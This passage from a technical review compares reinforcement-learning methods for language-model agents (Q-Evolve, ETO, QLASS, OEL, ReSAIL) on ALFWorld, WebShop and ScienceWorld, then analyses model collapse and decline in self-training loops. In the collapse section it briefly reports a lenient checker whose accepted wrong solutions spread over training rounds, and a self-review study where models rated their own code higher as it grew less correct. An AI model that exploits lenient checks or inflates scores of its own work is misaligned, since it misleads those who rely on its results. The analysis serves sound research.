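| ETO | 68.6 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
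| QLASS | 77.9 | 82.8 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 74.5 |
| Q-Evolve | 90.7 | 89.6 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.4 |

Q-Evolve has the highest score in every column, but about four-fifths of its lead over QLASS in average score comes from ALFWorld. On WebShop, its lead of 0.2 points amounts to a total reward of 0.4 over 200 shopping instructions, less than the reward for one perfect purchase. Step-by-step scoring may have less to add on WebShop because demonstrations average about five turns and the reward already gives partial credit.

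The ALFWorld scores correspond to 127 wins in 140 familiar rooms and 120 in 134 new ones, 18 and 9 more than QLASS. Two equally good agents that each win about 85% of their games would typically differ by about four points on test sets of this size. The 12.8-point lead in familiar rooms is about three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 6.8-point lead in new rooms is less certain. Both agents played the same games, so comparing their results game by game would be more precise.

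QLASS also uses more computation at test time, because it rates several candidate actions at each step, whereas Q-Evolve uses its critic only during training. The extra computation may matter as much as the difference in scores for an agent that acts often.

The comparison with ETO, Song and colleagues' own method, comes closest to testing step-by-step scoring. Like Q-Evolve, ETO starts from imitation and then learns from both expert demonstrations and the agent's failures. It pairs each failed attempt with an expert's attempt at the same task and trains the agent to prefer the expert's. Because it compares whole attempts, it cannot identify which step went wrong. Q-Evolve scored 22.1 points higher than ETO in ALFWorld's familiar rooms and 17.2 higher in new ones. The two methods also update the policy differently, so step scores may not account for the whole gap.

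Scoring individual steps doesn't always improve results. Song and colleagues tested a version of ETO that compares single actions, judging each by the final reward of the attempt that followed. With the original settings, the WebShop score fell from 67.4 to 8.3. With smaller updates and a stronger constraint on the policy, it reached 62.8, slightly below imitation alone. They suspect the estimates of each action's quality were inaccurate. Q-Evolve's critic may do better because it learns from many attempts before it scores a step.

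Some baseline scores deserve caution. In the row for the best of several attempts, the WebShop figure matches that of Lin and colleagues, who gave the agent six attempts per task. The other four figures match both their table and an earlier one by Song and colleagues, who used ten attempts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they took some of their results from earlier work. The table therefore compares results from several experiments, some two years older than others, though this does not affect Q-Evolve's own scores.

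PPO's low ALFWorld scores also date from 2024. Song and colleagues attribute them to unstable training, made worse by a reward that only distinguishes success from failure. Newer implementations of PPO do much better on ALFWorld, so Q-Evolve's lead of more than 60 points over this baseline is weak evidence of how it compares with online training today.

### Results with Llama-3-8B

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model and a partly different set of competitors. The most successful competitor combines ETO with a second model that writes a general plan for each task. *MPO* (2025) introduced this planner, which learns from pairs of plans, one that led to the highest completion rate and one that led to the lowest. Its plans leave out details such as "cabinet 4" so that they apply to more than one room.

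| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 63.3 | 65.3 | 57.0 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| ETO | 68.4 | 81.3 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| Imitation with MPO | 65.5 | 70.2 | 65.9 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| ETO with MPO | 70.2 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| Q-Evolve | 71.1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 89.6 | 90.3 |

Q-Evolve again comes first in every column. Its ALFWorld scores are almost the same as with Llama-2-7B, but imitation alone does far better here, so Q-Evolve's gain over imitation shrinks from 30.7 to 10.3 points in familiar rooms and from 22.4 to 9.7 in new ones. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports similar imitation scores, between 78.1% and 80.5%. Part of the large ALFWorld gain in the first experiment therefore came from imitation's low scores there.

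The pattern reverses on ScienceWorld, where Q-Evolve's improvement over imitation grows with the newer model, from 8.9 to 21.1 points on seen tasks and from 16.7 to 25.4 on unseen ones. ETO also improves much more with the newer model, so that model may be better at learning from its own attempts there. The results show that Q-Evolve works with more than one model family, but they do not support a simple rule about which models benefit most.

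### What each component contributes

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a method and run it again. Most of the ablation figures here come from a third-party summary of *Self-evolving LLM Agents with In-distribution Optimization*. The summary has at least one mistake, since it says that Zhang and colleagues tested only Llama-2-7B. However, all but one of the ablation figures pass a simple check, in that they correspond to a whole number of wins in 140 or 134 games.

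The first row of the table gives the final result, which the summary indicates took two rounds. The other Q-Evolve versions had one round.

| Version | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | Approximate wins in 274 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, two rounds | 90.7 | 89.6 | 247 |
| Full method, one round | 87.9 | 86.6 | 239 |
| No penalties from the environment's text | 83.6 | 82.7 | 228 |
| No weighted critic training | 83.6 | 76.1 | 219 |
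| No generalised advantage estimation | 74.3 | 74.6 | 204 |
| Advantage-weighted regression as the update | 64.3 | 67.9 | 181 |
| Imitation alone | 60.0 | 67.2 | 174 |
| Critic used only to choose actions at test time | 58.6 | 59.0 | 161 |

Two equally good agents that each win about 85% of their games will typically differ by eight or nine wins by chance. Removing the penalties lowers the total by 11 wins, which is close to that difference. Removing the weights that emphasise successful attempts and late steps lowers it by 20, mostly in new rooms. Both parts probably help, but how much is uncertain.

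The benefit of advantage estimation is clearer. Without it, the agent wins 35 fewer games, even though the demonstrations, the agent's attempts and the form of the policy update stay the same. The critic's forecasts are therefore much less useful when the agent learns from single-step scores.

Changing the policy update has an even larger effect. With advantage-weighted regression, the agent wins only seven more games than after imitation alone, whereas with the full method it wins 65 more. Good step scores evidently help this agent little without a suitable policy update.

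In the last row, the critic chooses among new actions for the imitation-trained agent. The low score fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the critic is unreliable outside its training data, but it is weak evidence that the critic hurts performance. The agent wins 13 fewer games with the critic than without it, and two equally good agents at this level would typically differ by 11 or 12 by chance.

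The table does not show how much of the improvement comes from staying in-distribution, because each ablation changes one part of a system that still trains on recorded data. A direct test would keep the critic, the step scores and the number of environment steps the same, and vary only how far the policy can move in each round. Worse performance under looser limits would be stronger evidence for the central claim, but if performance did not change, Q-Evolve's results might come more from better credit assignment and the repeated use of expert data.

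### The small contribution of later rounds

Q-Evolve's first round raises the agent's wins on ALFWorld from 174 to 239, and the second adds only eight, which could easily be chance. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. In *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025), the ALFWorld scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO using three random seeds had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, about the size of Q-Evolve's second-round gain.

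*Self-evolving LLM Agents with In-distribution Optimization* concludes in its abstract that "stable agent self-evolution is achievable". The published results support this for two or three rounds. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of rounds by hand, according to the third-party summary. Such short runs cannot show whether the agent would keep improving, level off or get worse after ten rounds. For comparison, ETO improved on ALFWorld only in its first round.

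A second round also has less to gain when the first has already brought the agent to 87%. After one round, the agent lost 35 of the 274 games, so a second round could have added at most 35 wins. A harder benchmark would better test whether repeated rounds are worthwhile.

### How many environment steps it needs

Online reinforcement learning repeatedly collects new attempts with the current policy and updates the policy on them. This keeps the training data close to the agent's current behaviour, but it requires many attempts. Q-Evolve collects a smaller set and combines it with the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B:

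| Method | Environment steps | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 320,000 | 59.4 | 67.7 |
| RLOO | 320,000 | 56.4 | 36.6 |
| GRPO | 320,000 | 39.7 | 32.2 |
| Imitation alone | 0 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 320,000 | 72.6 | 77.6 |
| Imitation, then RLOO | 320,000 | 75.0 | 51.4 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 320,000 | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| Q-Evolve, one round | 13,000 | 88.6 | 87.3 |

RLOO and GRPO evaluate an attempt by comparing its reward with those of other attempts at the same task, so they don't need the critic that PPO trains alongside the policy.

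The first three rows are a poor comparison for Q-Evolve because those agents had no demonstrations. The versions that start with imitation are fairer comparisons, since they differ from it mainly in what happens afterwards. PPO was the best of them overall. It did better than imitation alone in new rooms but slightly worse in familiar ones. Q-Evolve beat PPO by 16.0 points in familiar rooms and 9.7 in new ones, using about one twenty-fifth as many steps.

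If each attempt lasted between 10 steps and ALFWorld's usual limit of 50, the agent made between 260 and 1,300 attempts in the 13,000 steps, far fewer than the 3,321 training tasks. Needing so few attempts would be useful on real websites or with robots, where each attempt takes time and mistakes can do damage.

However, counting only the agent's own steps leaves out the demonstrations. ALFWorld's 3,321 demonstrations average 10.1 turns each, so they contain about 33,500 expert actions, more than twice the number of steps Q-Evolve collected. If those actions count equally, Q-Evolve used about 46,500 steps and imitation followed by PPO used about 353,500, which lowers the ratio from 25 to about 8. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* extracted a smaller set of 21,031 expert actions from ALFWorld, which would make the ratio about 10.

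In practice, an expert action may cost much more or much less than an agent's step. ALFWorld's demonstrations take little human effort because a program can produce them. A company that wants an agent to process insurance claims might need an expert to record thousands of examples. If a simulator cost less than those recordings, 320,000 practice steps could be the better choice.

Demonstrations can also be hard to replace. Song and colleagues trained agents on WebShop without them, starting from Llama-2-7B, which scored 17.9. ETO alone lowered the score to 12.5. Training the agent to imitate its own successes before applying ETO raised the score to 51.2, compared with 67.4 when ETO started from expert demonstrations. The third-party summary describes Q-Evolve's stability without expert data as an open question.

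Some methods score nearly as well with fewer demonstrations. When Lin and colleagues reduced the number of WebShop demonstrations from 1,938 to 1,000, the score for imitation alone fell from 63.1 to 21.7, but QLASS fell only from 70.3 to 67.3 and ETO from 67.4 to 66.7. Both could still practise on all 1,938 tasks. A similar experiment with Q-Evolve would show how much its efficiency depends on the number of demonstrations.

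Q-Evolve needed about 20,000 environment steps on ALFWorld, while QLASS needed 600,000. Most of the difference comes from QLASS's search trees, and the demonstrations do not explain it because both methods start from imitation. Environment steps do not measure computing time, though. The QLASS experiments on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld took four or five days on four or eight GPUs, including model training and search. Q-Evolve avoids the search but still trains a critic and a policy in every round.

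### Stronger results from online training

The online methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison perform worse than similar methods in other papers. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* reports an ALFWorld score of 80.4% for PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents scored 59.4 and 67.7 without imitation, and 72.6 and 77.6 after it. Different settings or longer training may explain the gap, but in either case the comparison does not show the highest scores online training can reach.

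Newer online methods match or exceed Q-Evolve's final scores. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model won 92.2% of ALFWorld games after online training and made a perfect purchase 71.9% of the time on WebShop. Imperfect purchases can also earn partial rewards, so the model's average WebShop score must be at least 71.9, above the 70.5 and 71.1 that Q-Evolve achieved with larger models. Even PPO reached an average WebShop score of 81.4 with the 7-billion-parameter model in *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*.

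These comparisons are rough because test conditions vary. *Depth Before Breadth* stops WebShop attempts after 15 turns, while *AdaStep* (2026) allows 30 and uses only eight simple tasks from ScienceWorld. Scores for the same algorithm can also differ widely between papers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO won 54.4% of ALFWorld games in *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* and 64.8% in *TrajEvolve*. A difference of three or four points between methods from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

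The newer results cast more doubt on whether Q-Evolve has the best scores than on whether it is efficient. An online method can reach 92% and still need many more attempts than Q-Evolve. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to train the same model with both methods, give both the same demonstrations and plot the scores against the number of environment steps.

An agent can score highly on ALFWorld without any training of the model's weights. The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reached 89% by looking up its past successes. ALFWorld is therefore a useful check that a training method works, but it no longer distinguishes well between the best methods.

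### What the scores leave out

ALFWorld's overall success rate can hide large differences between its six task types. *Depth Before Breadth* reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro, an older commercial model, won 60.3% of games with only instructions and no training on the tasks. It succeeded in 92.8% of games that required moving one object, but only 26.6% of those that required cooling something first. Zhang and colleagues' project page gives only overall success rates for Q-Evolve. An agent that wins 90% of games could be about equally good at all six types or still fail often at one.

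The split between seen and unseen rooms is also a weaker test of generalisation than its name suggests. With Llama-2-7B, imitation alone did better in new rooms (67.2) than in familiar ones (60.0), so the new rooms cannot be much harder. ScienceWorld is a more demanding test, since imitation scored 14.4 points lower on its unseen tasks than on its seen ones. Q-Evolve reduced this gap to 6.6 points, compared with about nine for QLASS and ETO. This is some evidence that Q-Evolve learns more than the details of its training tasks, although the unseen tasks are closely related to them.

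According to the project page, the gains carry over "across model families and scales". The three models come from different families, but all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show an effect of scale. Results for other methods suggest the benefit may change with size. ETO's improvement over imitation on seen ScienceWorld tasks fell from 6.4 points to 3.3 when Song and colleagues moved from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version.

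No independent replication of Q-Evolve appears to have been published by October 2026, four months after the paper. The third-party summary lists the project page as the code's location, but the page's text does not mention a code release. To replicate the results, other researchers would need the training settings as well as the method's description, because an algorithm's score can vary a lot between implementations, as PPO's results show.

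## How errors build up over repeated rounds

Zhang and colleagues ran Q-Evolve for only two or three rounds, while models in several other self-training loops got worse within three to five rounds. Errors can build up in three ways. The model can copy its own mistakes if the training accepts them. A useful but rare behaviour can drop out of the data by chance. And if a model learns from an earlier version of itself, a version that gets worse in one round becomes a worse teacher for the next.

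### Mistakes that the training accepts

Suppose an agent imitates every attempt that passes the checker from the earlier example, which accepts 95% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of wrong attempts to correct ones by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.2, so mistakes soon become rare. But if the checker always accepts one particular kind of wrong solution, the ratio of those solutions to correct ones grows by about 5% a round. If 5% of the agent's solutions are of that kind at the start and the rest are correct, their share reaches 8% after ten rounds and 41% after fifty, but it is still below 6% after three, so an experiment that short would hardly show the trend.

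The risk is greater when the model checks its own work. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review policy selected 5,000 of those programs, and the model trained on the selection. One policy accepted everything. Others used fixed checks, accepting programs that compiled, or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. Under self-review, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the quarter it scored highest.

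The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first try on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks. For each model, it includes only the fixed check and the self-review method that did best after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
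| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting score under every policy. Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training needs external checks, but three of the four models had their highest final score with self-review. On a second test, MBPP+, two models did best with no review. The results therefore show a general decline more clearly than which kind of review is better.

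The fixed checks were also weak. With Qwen2.5-Coder, 90% of the programs that passed the compile check in the fifth round ran properly, compared with 33% without review. But a program can run and still give the wrong answer, and no policy checked whether a program solved its task, so logic errors could pass into the next round's data.

Song, Cai and Zhao also prove that self-review can lose its effect. If p(c) is the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) is the probability that the reviewer accepts it, then the accepted programs have the distribution

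q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the reviewer gives every program the model is likely to write the same chance of acceptance, r(c) equals Z and the two cancel. The accepted programs then have the same distribution as the unreviewed ones. In the clearest case in the experiments, a model's scores for its own programs rose while the programs became less correct.

### Rare behaviours that disappear by chance

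A behaviour can also vanish without anyone rejecting it. Suppose an agent has a useful trick, such as checking under a cushion, that it uses in 1% of its attempts. The probability that 200 independent attempts contain no example of it is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If the next policy reproduces the frequencies in those 200 attempts exactly, there is a 13% chance that the trick disappears in the first round. Once its probability is zero, it cannot appear in any later sample. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 40% after three rounds and about 70% after ten, even though the process does not select against rare behaviours. The average probability across many such runs stays at 1%, because the trick becomes more common in the runs where it survives.

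Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a formula for the average loss of variety in this kind of process. They measure variety by the chance that two random attempts differ. If each round replaces the old policy with the frequencies in N samples, then

average variety after the round = (1 − 1/N) × variety before it.

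With 200 samples, variety falls by only about 5% in ten rounds. A developer tracking this measure would see almost no change, even though a behaviour that started at 1% would probably have disappeared.

Complete loss is less likely in a language model than in this calculation, because the model assigns some small probability to unseen text and can learn a behaviour from similar examples. But a behaviour whose probability falls from 1% to 0.01% will appear, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that makes a few hundred attempts a round is unlikely to see it again.

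### Replacing old data or keeping it

Researchers first studied these losses in models that generate text and images. The usual reference is a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues on model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' outputs gradually forget the rare parts of the original data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to models progressively losing information about the real data.

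The outcome depends on whether the old data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models collapsed when generated data replaced the real data, but not when it was added to the real data. Adding works because the original examples stay in the pool. If the original 200 attempts contain two examples of the trick, both are still there after ten rounds, whatever the later samples contain.

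Accumulating data across rounds can avoid collapse, but the generated data gradually outnumber the real data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the final model can then be worse than one trained only on the real data.

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, say it is still debated how far collapse goes and whether it is inevitable. They study an idealised game in which a generator sees valid sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. An adversary may mix the generator's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, into the examples. This mixing makes the task no harder if the generator has to succeed after a fixed number of different examples that is the same for every language. Under some weaker definitions of success, it makes certain collections of languages impossible to learn.

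That game is difficult partly because an example matching an earlier output might be valid or invalid. Agent developers have an advantage because they record which attempts came from an expert and which from the agent. Q-Evolve keeps the expert demonstrations in every round's pool, so the agent's attempts never fully replace them.

### Collapse caused by repeated random numbers

Some of the collapse in published experiments may come from the way the software draws random numbers. Liu and Han (2026) noted in *Break Step* that errors should in theory build up gradually, but Shumailov and colleagues' language models produced repeated phrases within ten rounds.

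A language model chooses each token partly at random. To make an experiment repeatable, researchers can set a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. In vLLM, a program for running language models, one seed set for a whole batch gives every request in the batch the same draws. Reusing the seed in the next round repeats those draws. Training makes the tokens that chance favoured in the first round more likely, and the same draws then favour them again.

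Liu and Han tested this with small models that continued passages from Wikipedia. Each round, the model wrote 4,200 continuations, a filter kept 2,100, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. After three rounds, two models gave these results under four ways of setting the seed:

| Same draws across a batch | Same draws in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
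|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The rapid loss of variety occurred only when both kinds of repetition were present. For seven models that lost variety under the repeated seed, the final variety score was between 0.045 and 0.38, compared with 0.98 or above when each request had its own seed. The damage also persisted after the seed stopped repeating. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed after three rounds of repetition, 46% of the StableLM-2 model's texts still opened with the phrase that had previously appeared in all of them.

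Even with corrected seeds, five of the eight models in the study still drifted slowly, which fits the gradual build-up that theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, although their variety scores stayed high. In one of them, 93% of the final texts contained a long run of symbols. Variety alone is therefore a poor test of whether a model still works properly.

The study covers models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with one run per setting, and the loss did not appear when the researchers made sampling less random. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model, where three-quarters of the texts in one round's data occurred between 54 and 60 times each. They did not check which other reports of rapid collapse have this cause, so their finding doesn't explain the field's results as a whole.

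They did not test agents either, but the same mistake could reduce the variety of an agent's attempts. If an agent tries one task repeatedly with the same seed and the environment always responds the same way, some attempts may be copies. If 200 attempts consist of 25 different ones, each repeated eight times, the chance of missing a behaviour that has a 1% probability per attempt rises from 13% to 78%.

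### How much outside data a loop needs

Zenil and colleagues also analyse a loop without any sampling error. If a new model R learns to reproduce the outputs of an old model Q, its average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unavoidable uncertainty in the old model's outputs. The loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which means that R equals Q. Perfect self-imitation therefore changes nothing. It causes no collapse, but it corrects no mistakes.

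To correct them, the loop needs another source. In the simplest version, each round mixes a fixed outside source P with the current model Q_t:

Q_{t+1} = αP + (1 − α)Q_t.

Here α is the outside share, between 0 and 1. Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − α)(Q_t − P),

so each round leaves a fraction 1 − α of the previous gap. With a constant outside share of 20%, ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original gap. Suppose an expert goes to the countertop first 90% of the time and an agent does so 40% of the time. After one round the agent's figure is 50%, and after ten rounds it is about 85%.

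The outside share can also change from round to round, in which case the fractions left by each round multiply together:

| Outside share in successive rounds | Gap left after ten rounds | Gap left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 100% | 100% |
| 20% throughout | 11% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50% |

The outside share shrinks towards zero in both of the last two rows, but only one closes the gap. Zenil and colleagues show that the gap disappears if the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. This condition holds for a pool that starts with one batch of real data and gains an equal batch of generated data each round, where the real share falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The mathematical model does not describe such a pool exactly, because the pool also contains outputs from older models, but it does show that collapse is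 not inevitable just because the share of real data shrinks.

Finite samples add new errors in every round. Zenil and colleagues prove that the average squared error still approaches zero if the product of the sample size and the outside share also grows without limit. With 200 samples and a 20% share in every round, the policy would approach the outside source but keep fluctuating around it. The outside source would also restore behaviours lost from the agent's own data, if it contains them.

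In Q-Evolve, the outside share could be large. If all the ALFWorld demonstrations went into the pool in the one-round experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, they made up about 72% of the pool's steps. However, α measures influence on the next policy. Q-Evolve weights each step by its advantage, so demonstration steps that the critic scores near zero have little effect on the update, even if there are many of them.

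### What a reward from the environment changes

The mixing model has no rewards, and its best possible result is a perfect copy of the outside source, so it cannot describe an agent that becomes better than its demonstrations. An environment can correct an agent without supplying examples. In self-play chess, an example given by Zenil and colleagues, the system generates nearly all the data itself, but the rules determine who wins.

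Suppose, as before, that an agent uses a trick in 1% of its attempts, and that attempts with the trick succeed 90% of the time and the others 30%. If the agent imitates only its successful attempts, the odds of it using the trick triple in each round, rising from 1 to 99 at the start to 243 to 99 after five rounds, a probability of 71%. The outside share of the data is zero throughout, so the mixing model would predict no improvement.

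A reward can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries. With 200 attempts, there is a 16% chance that the first round contains no successful example of the trick, which would leave the agent nothing to imitate. A harmless habit, such as opening an extra drawer, doesn't affect the reward, so its frequency drifts by chance, as in the calculation without rewards.

Q-Evolve also depends on a critic's scores, and neither the mixing model nor the odds calculation accounts for errors in those scores. These calculations can suggest when a loop is at risk, but they cannot predict how many rounds an agent such as Q-Evolve will keep improving for.

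### A student that becomes the next teacher

In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a summary of how an attempt turned out, and the student is trained to make the same choices without it. After a failed bathroom task, for instance, the summary might record that the cloths were on the countertop. The teacher then assigns a high probability to "go to countertop 1", and training raises the probability that the student assigns to that command without the summary.

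Online experiential learning (OEL), which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2026, repeats this process. In each round, the agent collects attempts, the model summarises them, and the student learns from the teacher. The updated student then collects new attempts and becomes the next teacher. It must therefore remain good at using a summary, even though its training does not directly exercise that ability.

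*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied such loops in agents that search the web. Existing methods improved the agents in the first round and then made them worse. In one version, the teacher received the same set of lessons at every step of an attempt. By the third round, the agent answered 64% of questions without first using any tools, and it had become worse at using the lessons when it received them. When the teacher received only lessons relevant to the current step, the agent gave no premature answers.

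When the student made the attempts and the teacher corrected them, performance rose at first, but the gains did not last. Training on the teacher's own successful attempts was more stable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the teacher, which is only the same model with extra information, may give poor advice once the student has gone badly off course. DAgger also corrects a learner in situations that the learner reaches, but it uses an expert that knows what to do there.

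The most stable method tested used general principles instead of details from particular attempts, chose the relevant principles at each step, and trained the agent on the teacher's successful attempts. Its gains lasted over the rounds tested, and the agent could still use new lessons. However, the teacher has to act in the environment to produce those attempts, which may be impossible when developers have only existing records.

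### How ReSAIL changes the training

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for that more restricted case. It works with recorded attempts and makes three changes to an existing self-distillation method.

The method first selects the steps where adding the summary most changes the teacher's predictions. It measures this change at every recorded step using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. On ALFWorld, the student learns only from the 5% of steps with the largest change. For example, if the summary records that the cloths are on the countertop, the step where the agent decides where to search will probably rank high, unlike the step where it closes a drawer.

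ReSAIL then averages the loss within each trajectory before combining trajectories, so that an attempt with many selected steps does not dominate. Finally, it adds a penalty to preserve the model's ability to teach. The full loss is

L = L_select + λ · L_retain.

L_select is the average KL divergence between the student without the summary and the teacher with it. L_retain is the average KL divergence between the student and the teacher when both have the summary. L_retain covers all recorded steps, including those the student does not otherwise learn from. The weight λ was 0.5 on ALFWorld.

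The retention penalty resembles the KL penalty in Q-Evolve, but it preserves a different behaviour. Keeping a model's actions stable when it has no summary does not guarantee that they stay stable when it has one, even though both depend on the same weights.

### Three rounds with and without ReSAIL

Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for three rounds. On ALFWorld, each round used 960 new attempts, which replaced those from the previous round. They added ReSAIL to OEL and to an offline version of SDPO, a similar method that reuses responses written at the start of the round. They also tested EPD, which imitates the teacher's responses, and filtered imitation, which copies the agent's successful attempts.

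The table gives the percentage of 128 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks completed after each round. Before training, the smaller model completed 39.6% and the larger one 57.0%.

| Method | 4B, round 1 | 4B, round 2 | 4B, round 3 | 8B, round 1 | 8B, round 2 | 8B, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 39.3 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
| EPD | 43.2 | 31.5 | 18.2 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
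| SDPO | 44.8 | 50.5 | 44.3 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 56.5 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

The larger model gained almost ten points in the first round with OEL, then fell to 41.4%, well below where it started. With ReSAIL, it improved in every round. Filtered imitation did not collapse on these tasks, but it gained less than seven points in three rounds. It was probably stable partly because success is determined by the outcome in the environment, so the method does not depend on a teacher that can deteriorate.

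Results on two other sets of tasks show how far the pattern extends. TextCraft is a text game in which the agent makes objects from ingredients. The table gives success rates before training and after the third round:

| Tasks and model | Before training | Filtered imitation | SDPO | SDPO with ReSAIL | OEL | OEL with ReSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ALFWorld tasks, 4B | 40.1 | 41.9 | 58.9 | 72.4 | 47.4 | 74.2 |
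| Familiar ALFWorld tasks, 8B | 49.5 | 52.1 | 61.2 | 82.0 | 58.3 | 82.8 |
| TextCraft, 4B | 61.3 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 43.7 | 64.0 |
| TextCraft, 8B | 64.0 | 58.7 | 51.0 | 73.3 | 51.3 | 73.7 |

OEL ended below its first-round score in all six combinations of model and task set, and SDPO did so in five. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the decline erased only part of both methods' gains over the untrained model. Filtered imitation was less stable on TextCraft, where the larger model's score fell from 66.0% after the first round to 58.7% after the third.

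Jin and colleagues report a spread for each score, but it comes from testing the same trained model with three random seeds. It therefore reflects random token sampling during the test and excludes variation between training runs, which could collect different attempts and produce models that behave differently. The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance because the pattern is consistent across models and tasks, but small differences between methods remain uncertain.

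### Whether a worse teacher causes the decline

To test the teaching ability directly, Jin and colleagues gave the smaller model the same set of summaries after every round. Before training, the summaries raised its success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 39.6% to 49.2%. They then trained it with OEL and ReSAIL's other changes but without the retention penalty. After three rounds, it scored 44.8% with the summaries and 45.6% without them, so the summaries no longer helped. When trained with the penalty, it scored 70.3% with the summaries and 67.2% without them.

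This supports the idea that the teacher deteriorates, but preserving the teacher may add little to performance in normal use, without summaries, within three rounds. The researchers replaced ReSAIL's retention penalty with one that kept the student close to the round's starting policy when neither had a summary. After three rounds, that version completed 65.9% of the tasks without summaries, almost as many as the 67.2% with ReSAIL's own penalty, but it was clearly worse at using summaries, scoring 62.2%. Most of the benefit in normal use may therefore come from limiting how far the policy moves in a round.

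The final score on unfamiliar tasks also depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. It was 45.6% with no penalty, 49.7% with λ at 0.01, 56.8% at 0.1, 67.2% at 0.5 and 63.3% at 1. A weak penalty allowed most of the decline, while the strongest one seems to have held back some useful learning. The first round of training on ALFWorld took about 23% more computing time with ReSAIL than with plain OEL.

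Learning faster from the teacher in the first round did not prevent a decline by the third. With only the selection of important steps added to OEL, the smaller model scored 61.5% on unfamiliar tasks after one round, compared with 57.3% for the full ReSAIL method. After three rounds it scored 37.8%, slightly below plain OEL.

Q-Evolve's critic and expert demonstrations give it some protection that OEL lacks. But its ALFWorld results cover only two rounds, and a method can improve for two rounds before it declines. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, OEL with the larger model scored 72.4% in the first round, 73.4% in the second, and 58.3% in the third.

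## Detecting decline and deciding when to stop

A decline like OEL's in the ReSAIL experiments may become visible too late to prevent the damage. Developers can still limit the loss by measuring the agent after every round and keeping the earlier versions. They need several measures, because an agent can decline in ways that a single measure doesn't detect.

| Measure | Sign of decline | What it can miss |
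|---|---|---|
| Success on held-out tasks, which training never uses | A fall too large to be chance | Lost abilities that the tasks do not test |
| Gap between training reward and independently checked success | A widening gap | Mistakes that pass both checks |
| Variety of actions | Fewer different actions in similar situations | Varied actions that ignore the task |
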